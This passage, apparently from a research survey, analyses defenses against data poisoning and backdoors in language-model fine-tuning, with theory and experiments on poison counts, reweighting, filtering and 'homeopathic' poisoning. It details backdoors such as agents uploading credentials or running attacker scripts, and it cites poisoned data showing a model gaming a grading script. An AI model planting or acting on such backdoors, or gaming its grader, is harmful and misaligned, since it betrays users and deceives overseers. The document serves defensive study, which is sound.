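A defense can give every poisoned example a low weight and still fail. If training continues until the model fits nearly every example, the low weights may only delay when it fits the poisoned ones. Effective contamination would then predict how soon the damage appears but not how severe it becomes.

### Linear regression with an exact fit

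Suppose a model predicts θ·x, starts from θ = 0, and has enough parameters to fit every example exactly. Gradient descent on the weighted squared error takes steps of the form

θ ← θ − η Σ w_i (θ·x_i − y_i) x_i

Each step adds multiples of the inputs x_i, so θ is always a combination of the inputs, whatever the weights. Only one such combination fits every example. If two did, their difference would also be a combination of the inputs, but it would be at right angles to every input because both give the same predictions. Only the zero vector meets both conditions. Any other exact fit equals this one plus a component at right angles to the inputs, so it is longer.

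With a small enough learning rate, gradient descent therefore ends at the shortest exact fit for any positive weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves the unweighted case.

Take a clean example with input (1, 0) and label 1, and a poisoned one with input (1, 1) and label −1. The second coordinate acts like a backdoor trigger. The only exact fit is θ = (1, −2), which predicts 1 without the trigger and −1 with it.

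If the poison's weight is above zero, its size changes only how long this takes. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight of 1 on the clean example and 0.01 on the poisoned one, the model first learns to predict about 1 for both inputs. Its prediction for the triggered input turns negative after about 700 steps. With a weight of 0.001 on the poisoned example, that takes about 7,000 steps. With a weight of exactly zero, the model settles at (1, 0) and never responds to the trigger.

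The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) also treats filtering as an extreme case of reweighting. This works for a single update, where a weight of 0.001 has almost the same effect as a weight of zero, but after unlimited training the two weights produce different models.

### Classification

The logistic loss for a yes-or-no label y = ±1 is log(1 + exp(−y θ·x)). If some θ gives every example the correct sign, the data are separable, and making that θ longer always lowers the loss. The parameters then grow without bound, but their direction converges to the maximum-margin direction, which is the unit vector θ that maximizes the smallest value of y θ·x. For the two examples above, this is again the direction of (1, −2).

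The weights drop out because of the shape of the loss. When an example's margin m = y θ·x is large, its loss is close to e^(−m), and a weight w turns this into

w e^(−m) = e^(−(m + ln(1/w)))

A weight of 0.001 is therefore equivalent to adding 6.9 to the margin. As the margins grow without limit, this fixed addition matters less and less.

This convergence can be extremely slow. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that the error in the direction shrinks at least as fast as 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps. Halving that bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million. The result applies to linear models, separable data, and weights that stay between two positive limits.

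### When examples conflict

Weights keep their effect if no model can fit all the data. Suppose the same input appears with label 1 at weight 1 and with label −1 at weight w. The prediction with the lowest squared error is

(1 − w) / (1 + w)

which is 0.82 for w = 0.1 and 0.98 for w = 0.01, however long training lasts. The poison's share of the weight here is w/(1 + w), so the prediction equals 1 minus twice the effective contamination.

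Language models behave similarly when identical prompts have different completions. If a question about refunds has the answer "30 days" at weight 1 and the false answer "60 days" at weight w, the best-fitting model gives the false answer a probability of w/(1 + w). For linear classifiers, Xu and colleagues prove that the data can be split into a separable part, where the weights stop mattering, and a non-separable part, where the weights determine the solution.

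An adversary can usually avoid direct conflict between poisoned and clean examples. A trigger makes the poisoned prompt different from every clean one, and a file of sentiment examples contains no clean answers to harmful questions for poisoned answers to contradict. Even slightly rewording a prompt may be enough for a large model to learn both answers.

### Experiments on long training

*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) brought this problem to wide attention. Byrd and Lipton trained image classifiers on 5,000 images of cats and 5,000 of dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but later in the 1,000 passes over the data, their effect became indistinguishable from that of equal weights. The effects began to converge long after the models had reached perfect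 accuracy on the training data.

They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, but the models trained with the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle.

An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did not. Weights also kept some effect in networks with batch normalization, which Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain. Removing some examples from one class changed the final predictions, and giving the remaining examples more weight did not undo that change.

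In one test that is closer to poisoning, Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the image labels. The class weights still had little effect because the network could fit the false labels too. The weights depended only on an image's recorded class, so they did not test whether a low weight on the flipped examples themselves would have helped.

Xu and colleagues extended the theory to some nonlinear networks. With an extremely weak penalty on the parameters, the best solution has the same margin for any bounded positive weights. They also expected weights learned by a second model during training to flatten to a constant once the classifier separates the data, and a small experiment supported this.

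Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove a broader result that allows the weights to change at every step, as long as each one tends to a positive constant. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is training with equal weights. For squared loss, linearly independent inputs and a small learning rate, a reweighted linear model converges to the same solution as one trained with equal weights. For wide neural networks, the gap between the predictions of the reweighted and equally weighted models shrinks toward zero as the width grows.

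The theorems were motivated by distribution shift, where some groups are rarer in the training data than in deployment, so "does not improve" refers to performance on those groups. Both theorems require training to continue indefinitely. The network theorem also assumes a fully connected network so wide that it behaves almost like a linear model during training. Fine-tuning a transformer may not meet these conditions.

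Zhai and colleagues also discuss a loss for which the weights keep their effect in linear classifiers. For a large margin m, this loss falls like 1/m^α instead of exponentially, so weighting an example acts like multiplying its margin by a constant, and this effect does not fade as margins grow. Language models ordinarily train on cross-entropy, which has an exponential tail.

### Tests on language models

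A direct test would be to fine-tune a language model on data containing known poisoned examples, give those examples a different fixed weight in each run, and train until the model fits every example. Recent experiments cover parts of this test.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the weights of selected examples while fine-tuning four open models with one to seven billion parameters. They used influence functions to choose the 2.5% of examples predicted to most affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weights had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. They also found no consistent relationship between weight and effect when they tried other weights.

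This may be because many other examples teach the same behavior, which makes the selected ones redundant. The exact-fit argument seems a weaker explanation, since it implies that deletion should work even when changing a positive weight does not.

Rewriting the responses had a much larger effect than deleting examples or doubling their weights. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a seven-billion-parameter model had a safety score of 0.84 after ordinary fine-tuning. Scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.83 after deletion and from 0.82 to 0.86 after doubling the weights. When Luo and colleagues replaced the responses with ones that oppose refusal, the score fell to 0.63 for randomly chosen examples and to 0.42 for one of the groups chosen by influence. The rewritten examples amount to a poisoning rate of 2.5%, but Luo and colleagues did not test whether low weights would have limited the damage.

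Weights can change a language model at ordinary training lengths. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) reports that weights affected how much general ability Gemma 2 2B lost in fine-tuning. When the method weighted tokens instead of whole sequences, most weights were close to 0 or 1, and the model had difficulty learning its new math task. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) found that adding weights after a filtering step helped only when the method accounted for how the optimizer rescales gradients. Allowing negative weights made training unstable.

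The most relevant evidence on poison comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who warn that small harmful gradients can accumulate over many updates. Their method still worked after 100 passes, whereas Booster's harmful score rose considerably. Harmful examples still had high losses after fine-tuning, so the model had not fitted every example and the exact-fit result did not yet apply. But raising the learning rate to 10⁻⁴, ten times the default, significantly increased the harmful score.

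### Stopping early

A defender can stop training before the model learns the down-weighted poison. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, analyze this in a simplified two-layer network. The network learns each distinction between classes at a time proportional to

1 / (σλ)

where σ measures how strongly the distinction appears in the data and λ is its effective weight. The weights change the order in which the network learns, but not where it ends up.

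They illustrate this with a small image classifier trained on two common classes and two rare ones. With equal weights, it learned to separate the common classes by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With higher weights on the rare classes, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. A defender wants the opposite effect, a long delay in learning a small group of examples.

The delay helps only if the model learns the customer's task before it learns the poison. Image classifiers often learn a backdoor faster than their main task. If a model learns a backdoor ten times as fast, giving the poisoned examples a weight of 0.1 only makes it learn both at the same time, and the defender needs a much lower weight for the model to learn the task first.

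Judging by Byrd and Lipton's BERT experiment, stopping after three or four passes would leave a wide margin. The defenses described earlier typically train for much longer, and Hu and colleagues make 20 passes. By then, plain fine-tuning has fitted nearly every example, although a model trained with well-chosen weights may not have. Zhai and colleagues also caution that in realistic tests of distribution shift, reweighting often failed to beat plain training even with early stopping.

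### Adapters and regularization

Low-rank adapters are rarely too small to fit every example. The rank-8 adapter described earlier has about 4.2 million parameters, while 1,000 completions of 100 tokens each contain only 100,000 tokens to fit. Parameter counts alone do not determine what a model can learn, but these counts give little reason to expect an adapter to be too small to fit the poisoned examples.

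*Thumb on the Scale* (2025) shows that the choice of weights matters when capacity is short because a developer retrains only the last layer of a network and has more examples than parameters. The paper also cites evidence that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones. For partial fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B, *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that making more layers trainable delayed overfitting but eventually made it stronger. Freezing layers may therefore limit the eventual damage without preventing early damage.

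Regularization can preserve the weights' effect permanently by penalizing distance from the starting model. In the two-example problem, suppose the poison has weight 0.01 and we add the penalty (μ/2)‖θ‖² to half the weighted squared error. With μ = 0.1, the final prediction is 0.89 without the trigger and 0.72 with it, so the backdoor never works. With μ = 0.001, the triggered prediction is −0.82, so the backdoor works. The penalty has to be strong enough to outweigh the poison but weak enough to let the model learn the clean example.

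This also worsens the fit to clean data. In the first case, the clean prediction falls short of 1. Zhai and colleagues prove a general form of this tradeoff for very wide networks and squared loss. If the regularized model's training loss falls below δ, its predictions differ from those of plain training by at most a multiple of √δ. A penalty that leaves the training loss almost at zero therefore cannot make the weights matter much.

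Common weight decay settings may be far too weak to restore the effect of example weights. Nguyen and colleagues use a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a weight decay of 0.1, which together shrink each adapter parameter by one part in a million per step, or about 0.13% over the roughly 1,260 steps in twenty passes. Byrd and Lipton found that regularization restores the weights' effect, but the L2 penalty in their image experiments shrank parameters by about 6% per pass for up to 1,000 passes. Their finding does not carry over to a decay as small as Nguyen and colleagues'.

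### Removing examples completely

A weight of exactly zero avoids the problem because the removed example contributes nothing, however long training lasts. A trimmed loss has the same advantage for the examples it excludes at the end of training. But any poison the filter misses has full weight, so hard removal depends more on finding the right examples.

Rosser and Lee (2026), in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested data removal on a training set whose bad examples were known. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 benign conversations. Training on this mixture makes a model give misaligned answers on unrelated subjects too. Each method below removed 6,000 examples in total before retraining.

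| How they chose what to remove | Bad examples left | Share of remaining data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 50% | 18.7% |
| At random | 2,981 | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence function | 1,751 | 29% | 12.2% |
| Similarity of activation changes | 1,942 | 32% | 6.1% |
| Classifier on activations | 1,417 | 24% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 163 | 3% | 0.0% |

The judge's result suggests that a filter need not be perfect. Even if the model fitted the 163 remaining bad examples, that did not spread to its other answers. The exact-fit argument shows only that a model fits poisoned examples, not that it generalizes from them. The table also shows that effective contamination is an incomplete measure, since the activation method left slightly more bad data than the influence function but led to half as many misaligned answers.

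Removal worked much less well on ordinary behaviors such as bold formatting or presenting both sides of a question. Rosser and Lee removed the 10% or 25% of examples that seemed most responsible for each behavior, which generally worked no better than removing examples at random. They suspect that the model learned many of these behaviors before fine-tuning. Refusal was the main exception, which is relevant to defending against an adversary who deletes refusals.

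Discarding some clean data by mistake may do little harm on average. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) describes removing the 10% of sequences that a model seemed most likely to memorize. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by at most 1.6%, and accuracy on each benchmark changed by at most 1.7 percentage points. But averages can hide the loss of a rare subject. Soft weights reduce this risk, because a model that trains long enough will also learn clean examples that the defense wrongly gave a low weight.

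### The breakdown point as training lengthens

The two-example problem shows how quickly a soft defense can lose its protection. Let e be the effective contamination, with weights that sum to 1, and count a negative prediction for the triggered input as breakdown. When e is small, this happens after about 0.69/(ηe) steps, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. After T steps, the largest tolerable effective contamination is therefore about

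0.69 / (ηT)

Suppose a defense identifies all the poison and gives each poisoned example a hundredth of the weight of a clean one. With many copies of the two examples and a learning rate of 0.1, the original contamination fraction at which the model breaks down is:

| Training steps | Equal weights | Poison at 1/100 of the clean weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 0.07% | 6% |
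| 100,000 | 0.007% | 0.7% |

For any fixed positive weight, the breakdown point tends to zero as training lengthens. If the poisoned examples instead share the clean examples' input, the defense with a hundredfold difference in weight tolerates up to 99% contamination at any training length. The figures for a language model would differ, but the same defense could look excellent or useless depending on how long the experiment ran and whether the poison conflicted with clean data.

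Weights that keep falling during training can avoid this decline. In the two-example problem, the backdoor appears once the learning rate times the sum of e over all steps reaches about 0.69. If e falls like 1/t², that sum has a finite limit, and the defense can hold indefinitely if the limit is low enough. If e falls like 1/t, the sum grows without bound and the backdoor eventually appears. Nguyen and colleagues' weights can keep falling because the gap in scores between benign and harmful examples widened during training, but nothing guarantees how fast they fall.

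## Backdoors that need a fixed number of examples

The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor barely grows with the size of the fine-tuning set, so backdoors do not fit the assumption that tolerance scales with set size.

### 250 documents in pretraining

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each training corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

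The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's own text. An increase above 50 meant the writing was visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest model in its standard run. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smaller corpus and 0.00016% of the larger one. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might have offset some protection from the extra clean text. To check this, the researchers trained the two smallest models on half and double the standard amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well.

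Another test used three checkpoints of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the last of which had seen four times as much clean text as the first. Training resumed from each checkpoint with new poison that taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Four fully poisoned batches were enough to install this backdoor at all three checkpoints.

### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 examples

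Souly and colleagues planted the same language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Clean examples were English questions with English answers, and poisoned ones had the trigger in the question and were answered in German. The attack success rate passed 80% once the set contained 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether it had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Those poisoned examples made up 5% to 9% of the smallest set but only 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

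They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger. A curve fitted to the results gives the attack success rate for m poisoned examples in a set of n:

0.86 · n^(−0.86^m)

By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and 34 when n is 100,000. For a fixed success rate, m grows roughly like log log n. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same data, so the curve is better evidence that m depends weakly on n than it is of an exact law.

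The Llama experiment is a weaker test than it seems. Each set contained as many refusals as poisoned examples, so half of its examples about harmful requests were poisoned, whatever the poisoned fraction of the whole set. The experiment therefore does not show what would happen if a defender added 10,000 more refusals. The German backdoor has no such fixed ratio, so it is better evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the set.

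### The count depends on the behavior

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs. Its backdoor makes a software agent upload the user's credentials when the system date is in 2026. The paper counts the backdoor as installed if it works on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when nearly half the set was poisoned. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

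Simpler behaviors need fewer poisoned examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) trained a small model to flag malicious prompts, with a backdoor that lets them through if they cite a certain technical standard. Ten poisoned examples had almost no effect, 20 worked on 73% of triggered prompts on average, and 25 worked on all of them in the only run with 25.

More demanding attacks can need far more poisoned examples. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor that makes a command-line agent download and run an attacker's script. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then put the model through clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The backdoor did not appear in any of their runs with 250 poisoned documents.

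| Backdoored behavior | Model and stage | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| Let malicious prompts through | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, fine-tuning | About 23 for 90% success |
| Comply with harmful requests | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | About 30 for 80% success |
| Switch to German | GPT-3.5-Turbo, fine-tuning | 50 to 90 for 80% success |
| Write gibberish | 600M to 13B models, pretraining | 250 succeed, 100 fail |
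| Upload credentials | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 750 to 1,000 for 90% success |
| Run an attacker's script | Qwen3 4B, pretraining | 250 fail, about 500,000 give 93% |

The last figure is for a trigger that occurs naturally in file paths, and a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command.

These counts are not sharp thresholds. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models on the same combination of poisoned and clean examples, changing only the random seed. The backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%, although the final training losses were almost identical. A defender who plans around a count should therefore use the lowest one at which a backdoor has worked, not the typical one.

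### Why more clean data need not dilute the poison

The two-example problem from the previous section suggests a reason for the near-constant count. There, the backdoor appears after about 0.69/(ηe) steps, where η is the learning rate and e is the poison's share of the weight. With equal weights, e is m/n. One pass through the data in batches of B examples takes n/B steps. Setting the two numbers of steps equal gives

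m = 0.69 B/η

The number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs does not depend on the size of the set, n, if the defender trains for one pass. A set ten times as large dilutes the poison tenfold in each step, but one pass through it takes ten times as many steps. If the defender instead trained for a fixed number of steps, the required number of poisoned examples would grow in proportion to n.

The formula also implies that a lower learning rate requires more poison, which is what Souly and colleagues found. When they reduced GPT-3.5-Turbo's learning rate by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. The formula predicts a sixteenfold increase, so it overestimates the size of the effect.

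In the experiments on the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when they filled a larger share of each batch. The researchers suspect that the model has to take a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data, and that packing more poisoned examples into one batch doesn't add steps.

If so, extra clean data could help the adversary. With batches of 32, a set of 1,000 examples has about 31 batches, so 100 poisoned examples average roughly three per batch. In a shuffled set of 100,000, they land in about 98 different batches. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can also strengthen poison through what the model learns from it.

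### The tolerated fraction and the required removal rate

Let m₀ be the number of poisoned examples that is enough to plant a given backdoor. The breakdown point for a set of n examples is then at most

m₀ / n

which tends to zero as n grows. A filter that faces m poisoned examples has to leave fewer than m₀ of them, so it must remove more than a share

1 − m₀/m

of the poison. The size of the set does not appear in this expression. Taking m₀ = 90, the upper end of the range for the German backdoor, gives these figures for two set sizes:

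| | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest tolerable fraction without a filter | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| Removal needed against 900 poisoned examples | 90% | 90% |
| Removal needed if 5% of the set is poisoned | 82% | 99.8% |

An adversary who controls a fixed share of the data is much harder to stop in the larger set, but the set's size makes no difference if the adversary can poison only a fixed number of examples. With 5% of a million examples, the adversary controls 50,000, and the filter must miss fewer than 90 of them to prevent the backdoor.

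When poisoned and clean examples overlap, a filter that removes most of the poison also removes much of the clean data. Suppose a filter gives each example a suspicion score, the scores of both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and the poison's average is two standard deviations higher. Removing 90% of the poison would also remove 24% of the clean data, and removing 99.8% would remove about 82%. Hu, Hu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about pretraining data, where they expect filters would need to find nearly all the poison.

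Several filters described earlier do not meet this standard. Wan and colleagues removed half the poison, which works only if the adversary supplied fewer than 2m₀ examples. The language-model judge tested by Rosser and Lee left 163 bad examples, which would be enough to install most of the fine-tuning backdoors in the first table.

Low effective contamination can be falsely reassuring in such cases. If 100 poisoned examples survive in a set of a million, they have only 0.01% of the weight, but the German backdoor would probably still work.

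A similar requirement applies to soft weights. In the two-example problem, giving each poisoned example a fraction w of a clean example's weight raises the number of poisoned examples the backdoor needs from m₀ to m₀/w for one pass through the data. The defense works against m poisoned examples only if w is below m₀/m. For m₀ = 90 and 50,000 poisoned examples, w must be below 0.0018, and each additional pass lowers this limit.

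### Why this does not contradict the classical theorems

Kearns and Li's limit allows a learner to reach 5% error with up to 4.8% malicious examples, however large the set is. A model with a backdoor can meet that standard because error in their theorem is measured on the clean distribution, where triggered inputs are almost absent. If the trigger appears in one clean input in a million, getting every triggered input wrong adds at most 0.0001 percentage points to the model's error.

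The attack success rate measures performance on a different distribution, in which every input contains the trigger. Few or no clean examples are relevant to how the model should respond to these inputs, so the adversary has few or none to match. If there are none, the classical reasoning implies that no positive fraction of poisoned examples is safe. It does not give the value of m₀, which depends on how many examples the model needs to learn the behavior when no clean examples contradict it.

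Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, make this exact for classifiers with two labels. They define the memorization capacity of a learning problem as the largest number k of separate sets of inputs X₁, …, X_k with the following property. For every way of assigning one label to each set, some classifier available to the learner

- gives every input in each X_i the assigned label, and
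- agrees with the correct classifier on clean inputs with probability 1.

The capacity counts how many irrelevant facts the learner can memorize without making mistakes on clean data. The relevant sets for a backdoor are those an adversary can produce by adding a permitted trigger to inputs with one of the two labels.

If the capacity for such sets is at least 1, a backdoor attack exists. The adversary needs about

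(V + ln(1/δ)) / a

poisoned examples, up to a constant. Here V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how complex a labeling the learner can fit, a is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the chance that the whole attack fails. The number of clean examples does not appear. With V = 100, a = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and a constant of 1, this comes to 1,030 poisoned examples, or about 10% of a set of 10,000 and 0.1% of a set of a million.

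The proof assumes that the learner picks a classifier with no errors on the training set, including the poisoned examples. If the capacity is zero, no attack of this kind can succeed, because any classifier that gave triggered inputs the attacker's chosen label would also make mistakes on clean inputs.

The two-example problem has a positive capacity because its clean inputs use only the first coordinate, which leaves the second free for a trigger. More generally, if clean inputs lie in an s-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, a linear classifier has a capacity of at least d − s. Its capacity is zero if clean inputs fill a solid region around the origin, because any tilt of the boundary would mislabel some of them.

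A language model is closer to the first case, because countless possible input strings never occur in clean text and the model has ample capacity to learn special responses to them. The formula gives no useful estimate of m₀ for such a model, since a bound based on V would be far larger than the few dozen examples that were enough in experiments.

Manoj and Blum also show that learning a backdoor-resistant classifier is statistically as hard as filtering out enough of the poison, because any method for one can be turned into a method for the other. This assumes that the learner knows which kinds of triggers are possible and has enough clean data, and that poison makes up less than a modest fraction of the set. The result applies even to defenses that never explicitly identify poison.

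### Evidence that the share still matters

Not all results support the idea that a backdoor needs a fixed number of examples. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied an attack in which an annotator adds a trigger to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful of two responses as better. The goal is a universal backdoor, which makes the model comply with any harmful request containing the trigger.

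Without poisoning, the reward model preferred the safer response about 73% of the time. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, or 212 examples, it did so only 42.5% of the time on triggered prompts. But the language model trained against the reward model stayed safe until about 5% of the data was poisoned, or roughly 2,100 examples.

The reinforcement learning stage may explain the difference. The adversary's prompts carry over to that stage, but the adversary no longer writes or labels the responses. The model has to produce a harmful response to a triggered prompt by itself before the poisoned reward can reinforce that behavior, and more poisoned prompts give the model more chances to do so.

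Rando and Tramèr suggest that the poisoned share of the dataset matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. Two passes at 3% poison showed the model more poisoned prompts than one pass at 5%, but produced a weaker backdoor. This is thin evidence, because seeing the same prompt twice may teach less than seeing two different ones. They also used a single dataset size, so the share and the count rose together in all their other runs. The 5% threshold could equally be a threshold of 2,100 examples, and a test on a dataset ten times as large would show which it is.

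The agent experiments are another hint that dilution can matter. With 50,000 poisoned documents and a rare string as the trigger, the backdoor worked on 20.8% of prompts in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but on 0.8% in a larger model trained on 100 billion tokens. Each figure comes from one run, and success varied widely between seeds in that study, so the gap may be due to chance.

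### Fading under clean training

A backdoor can weaken if training continues on clean data. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 further clean examples brought the attack success rate close to zero, however much poison the model had seen. Poison placed at the end worked if there were at least 100 examples, but not when the learning rate fell steadily toward zero. Poison worked best when it was spread evenly through the set, as happens with ordinary shuffling. A provider could therefore gain some protection by training on the least trusted data first, without detecting the poison.

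Targeted training removes a backdoor much faster. Training on about 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate of GPT-3.5-Turbo's language-switching backdoor to below 30%. However, a defender would have to know or guess the backdoored behavior to write such examples.

Hu, Hu and colleagues found much less fading. Their most successful backdoor, planted by 0.1% poison in pretraining, worked on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning on more than 140,000 clean examples, and on 92.7% after two further stages of training. The poison for that backdoor consisted of documents that stated the malicious rule in ordinary prose, such as a fake software changelog. Poisoning with sample conversations that showed the behavior reached only 3.2%. The prose may teach the model something like a fact, which later training in tool use doesn't correct.

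### Larger models

Most of the evidence suggests that larger models are easier to poison. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 were poisoned. Larger models picked up harmful behavior from the same data more readily, except in the Gemma 2 series, which probably showed the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues call the evidence for backdoors in particular suggestive but inconclusive.

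Two later results also suggest that larger models are easier to backdoor. Lelle found that five poisoned examples had no effect on a 1.5-billion-parameter model but worked 58% of the time on a 7-billion-parameter one. In the agent experiments, which trained all models on the same amount of text with the same poison, the success rate rose from 13% at 0.6 billion parameters to 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. By contrast, Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, though that range is narrow.

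Poisoned examples that were too few to backdoor one model may therefore be enough to backdoor its larger successor, even if the provider fine-tunes both on the same file with the same filter.

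## Poison whose effect depends on the rest of the data

Extra clean data does little to weaken a backdoor that needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, and with some kinds of poison it creates the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 poisoned examples that had no visible effect alone. When they added 100,000 clean examples, the model learned the backdoor. They call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

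The result contradicts the assumptions behind most reweighting defenses that lowering the poison's share never increases the harm and that a defender can score each example without looking at the rest of the set.

### Number lists that teach German

Clarke and colleagues made the poisoned examples by telling a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then having it continue number sequences for a user named Michael. The same model wrote the clean examples without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. A filter kept only lists of integers, so the training data contained no German words. Earlier research had found that a model can pick up a trait from another copy of itself through unrelated data like this, an effect called subliminal learning.

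After fine-tuning, they asked each model everyday questions, such as a request for a short story, and counted the answers in German.

| Training data | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0% |
| The same lists, for as many steps as the largest mixture | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned lists | At most 4% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists | 72% |

The model trained on the mixture never answered in German when the prompt contained a different name or none. The second and third rows rule out longer training or more poison as the explanation. Repetition isn't necessary either, since a model that saw 50,000 poisoned lists and a million clean ones only once each answered Michael in German 84% of the time.

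In a set of 30,000 lists, the rate was 0% with no poison, 58.7% with 30% poison and 0% when every list was poisoned. In a second, independent set of runs, the rate also rose and fell, but it was only 36.7% at 30% poison and peaked at 35% poison. This rise and fall therefore seems reliable, but the height and position of the peak do not.

### Misalignment and other traits

Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern with a more harmful trait. Their poisoned examples showed a model gaming the stated scoring rule on small tasks, under a system prompt that made passing the grading script its only goal. Developers use such "inoculation prompts" hoping the model will link the bad behavior to the instruction and behave well when the instruction is absent. The clean examples were the untrained model's answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt.

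Every training set had 970 examples, and every run took the same number of steps. With only poisoned examples, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. With 20% poison, the rate was 15.7%, and one answer told a user to just wait after a child might have swallowed a button battery. Under the ordinary prompt, the rate was 4.5%. The figures for trained models come from each run's worst pass through the data. This inflates them slightly, and even models trained on only clean examples scored 5.4%.

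Two other experiments show that the effect does not require subliminal learning. In one, the poisoned examples gave obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, again for a user named Michael. With 600 of these, Qwen3-8B took on a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples with names from the same book that are still in use raised that to 71.9%. However, the model that judged the answers was lenient. A person who checked a sample of the answers it had marked positive for another model found a coherent persona in only 55.5%.

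The other experiment used a small classifier of handwritten digits. The poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, labeled as 7. The experiment tested whether the patch would also make the classifier label other digits as 7. This happened for 9.8% of the other digits when the training set contained 500 poisoned images and no clean digits from 0 to 4. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 raised the rate to 60.5%. Training took the same number of steps in both cases, so with the clean digits added, the classifier was trained on each poisoned image about 8 times instead of 38, yet the backdoor was stronger.

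### Which clean data has this effect

The poison has its full effect only when the clean data resembles it but lacks its trigger and trait. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the rate of German answers fell to 0%. Replacing half of them reduced it from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the answers to the instructions. In the misalignment experiment, the matching tasks gave a rate of 15.7%, general instructions gave 9.7%, and math problems gave 6.0%.

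The amount of poison also matters, because models need clean data to learn the backdoor only when that amount is intermediate. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn any German. At that level of poison, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor, apparently because many batches then contained no poison. Gemma-3-4b, a smaller model, began to learn the backdoor from poison alone once it had about 50,000 poisoned lists.

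The evidence comes from two small language models and one image classifier, all trained on data the researchers constructed. Nearly all the language-model runs used low-rank adapters. When the researchers fine-tuned all of Gemma's weights, it learned the backdoor in all nine runs but later lost it completely in six. The optimizer mattered more, since Gemma never answered in German when trained with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models. A provider's fine-tuning runs could therefore be much more or much less prone to this effect.

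### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple explanation. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael), so these examples alone don't determine whether German goes with the task or the trigger. Clean examples contain the task without German, so the trigger predicts German better than the task does.

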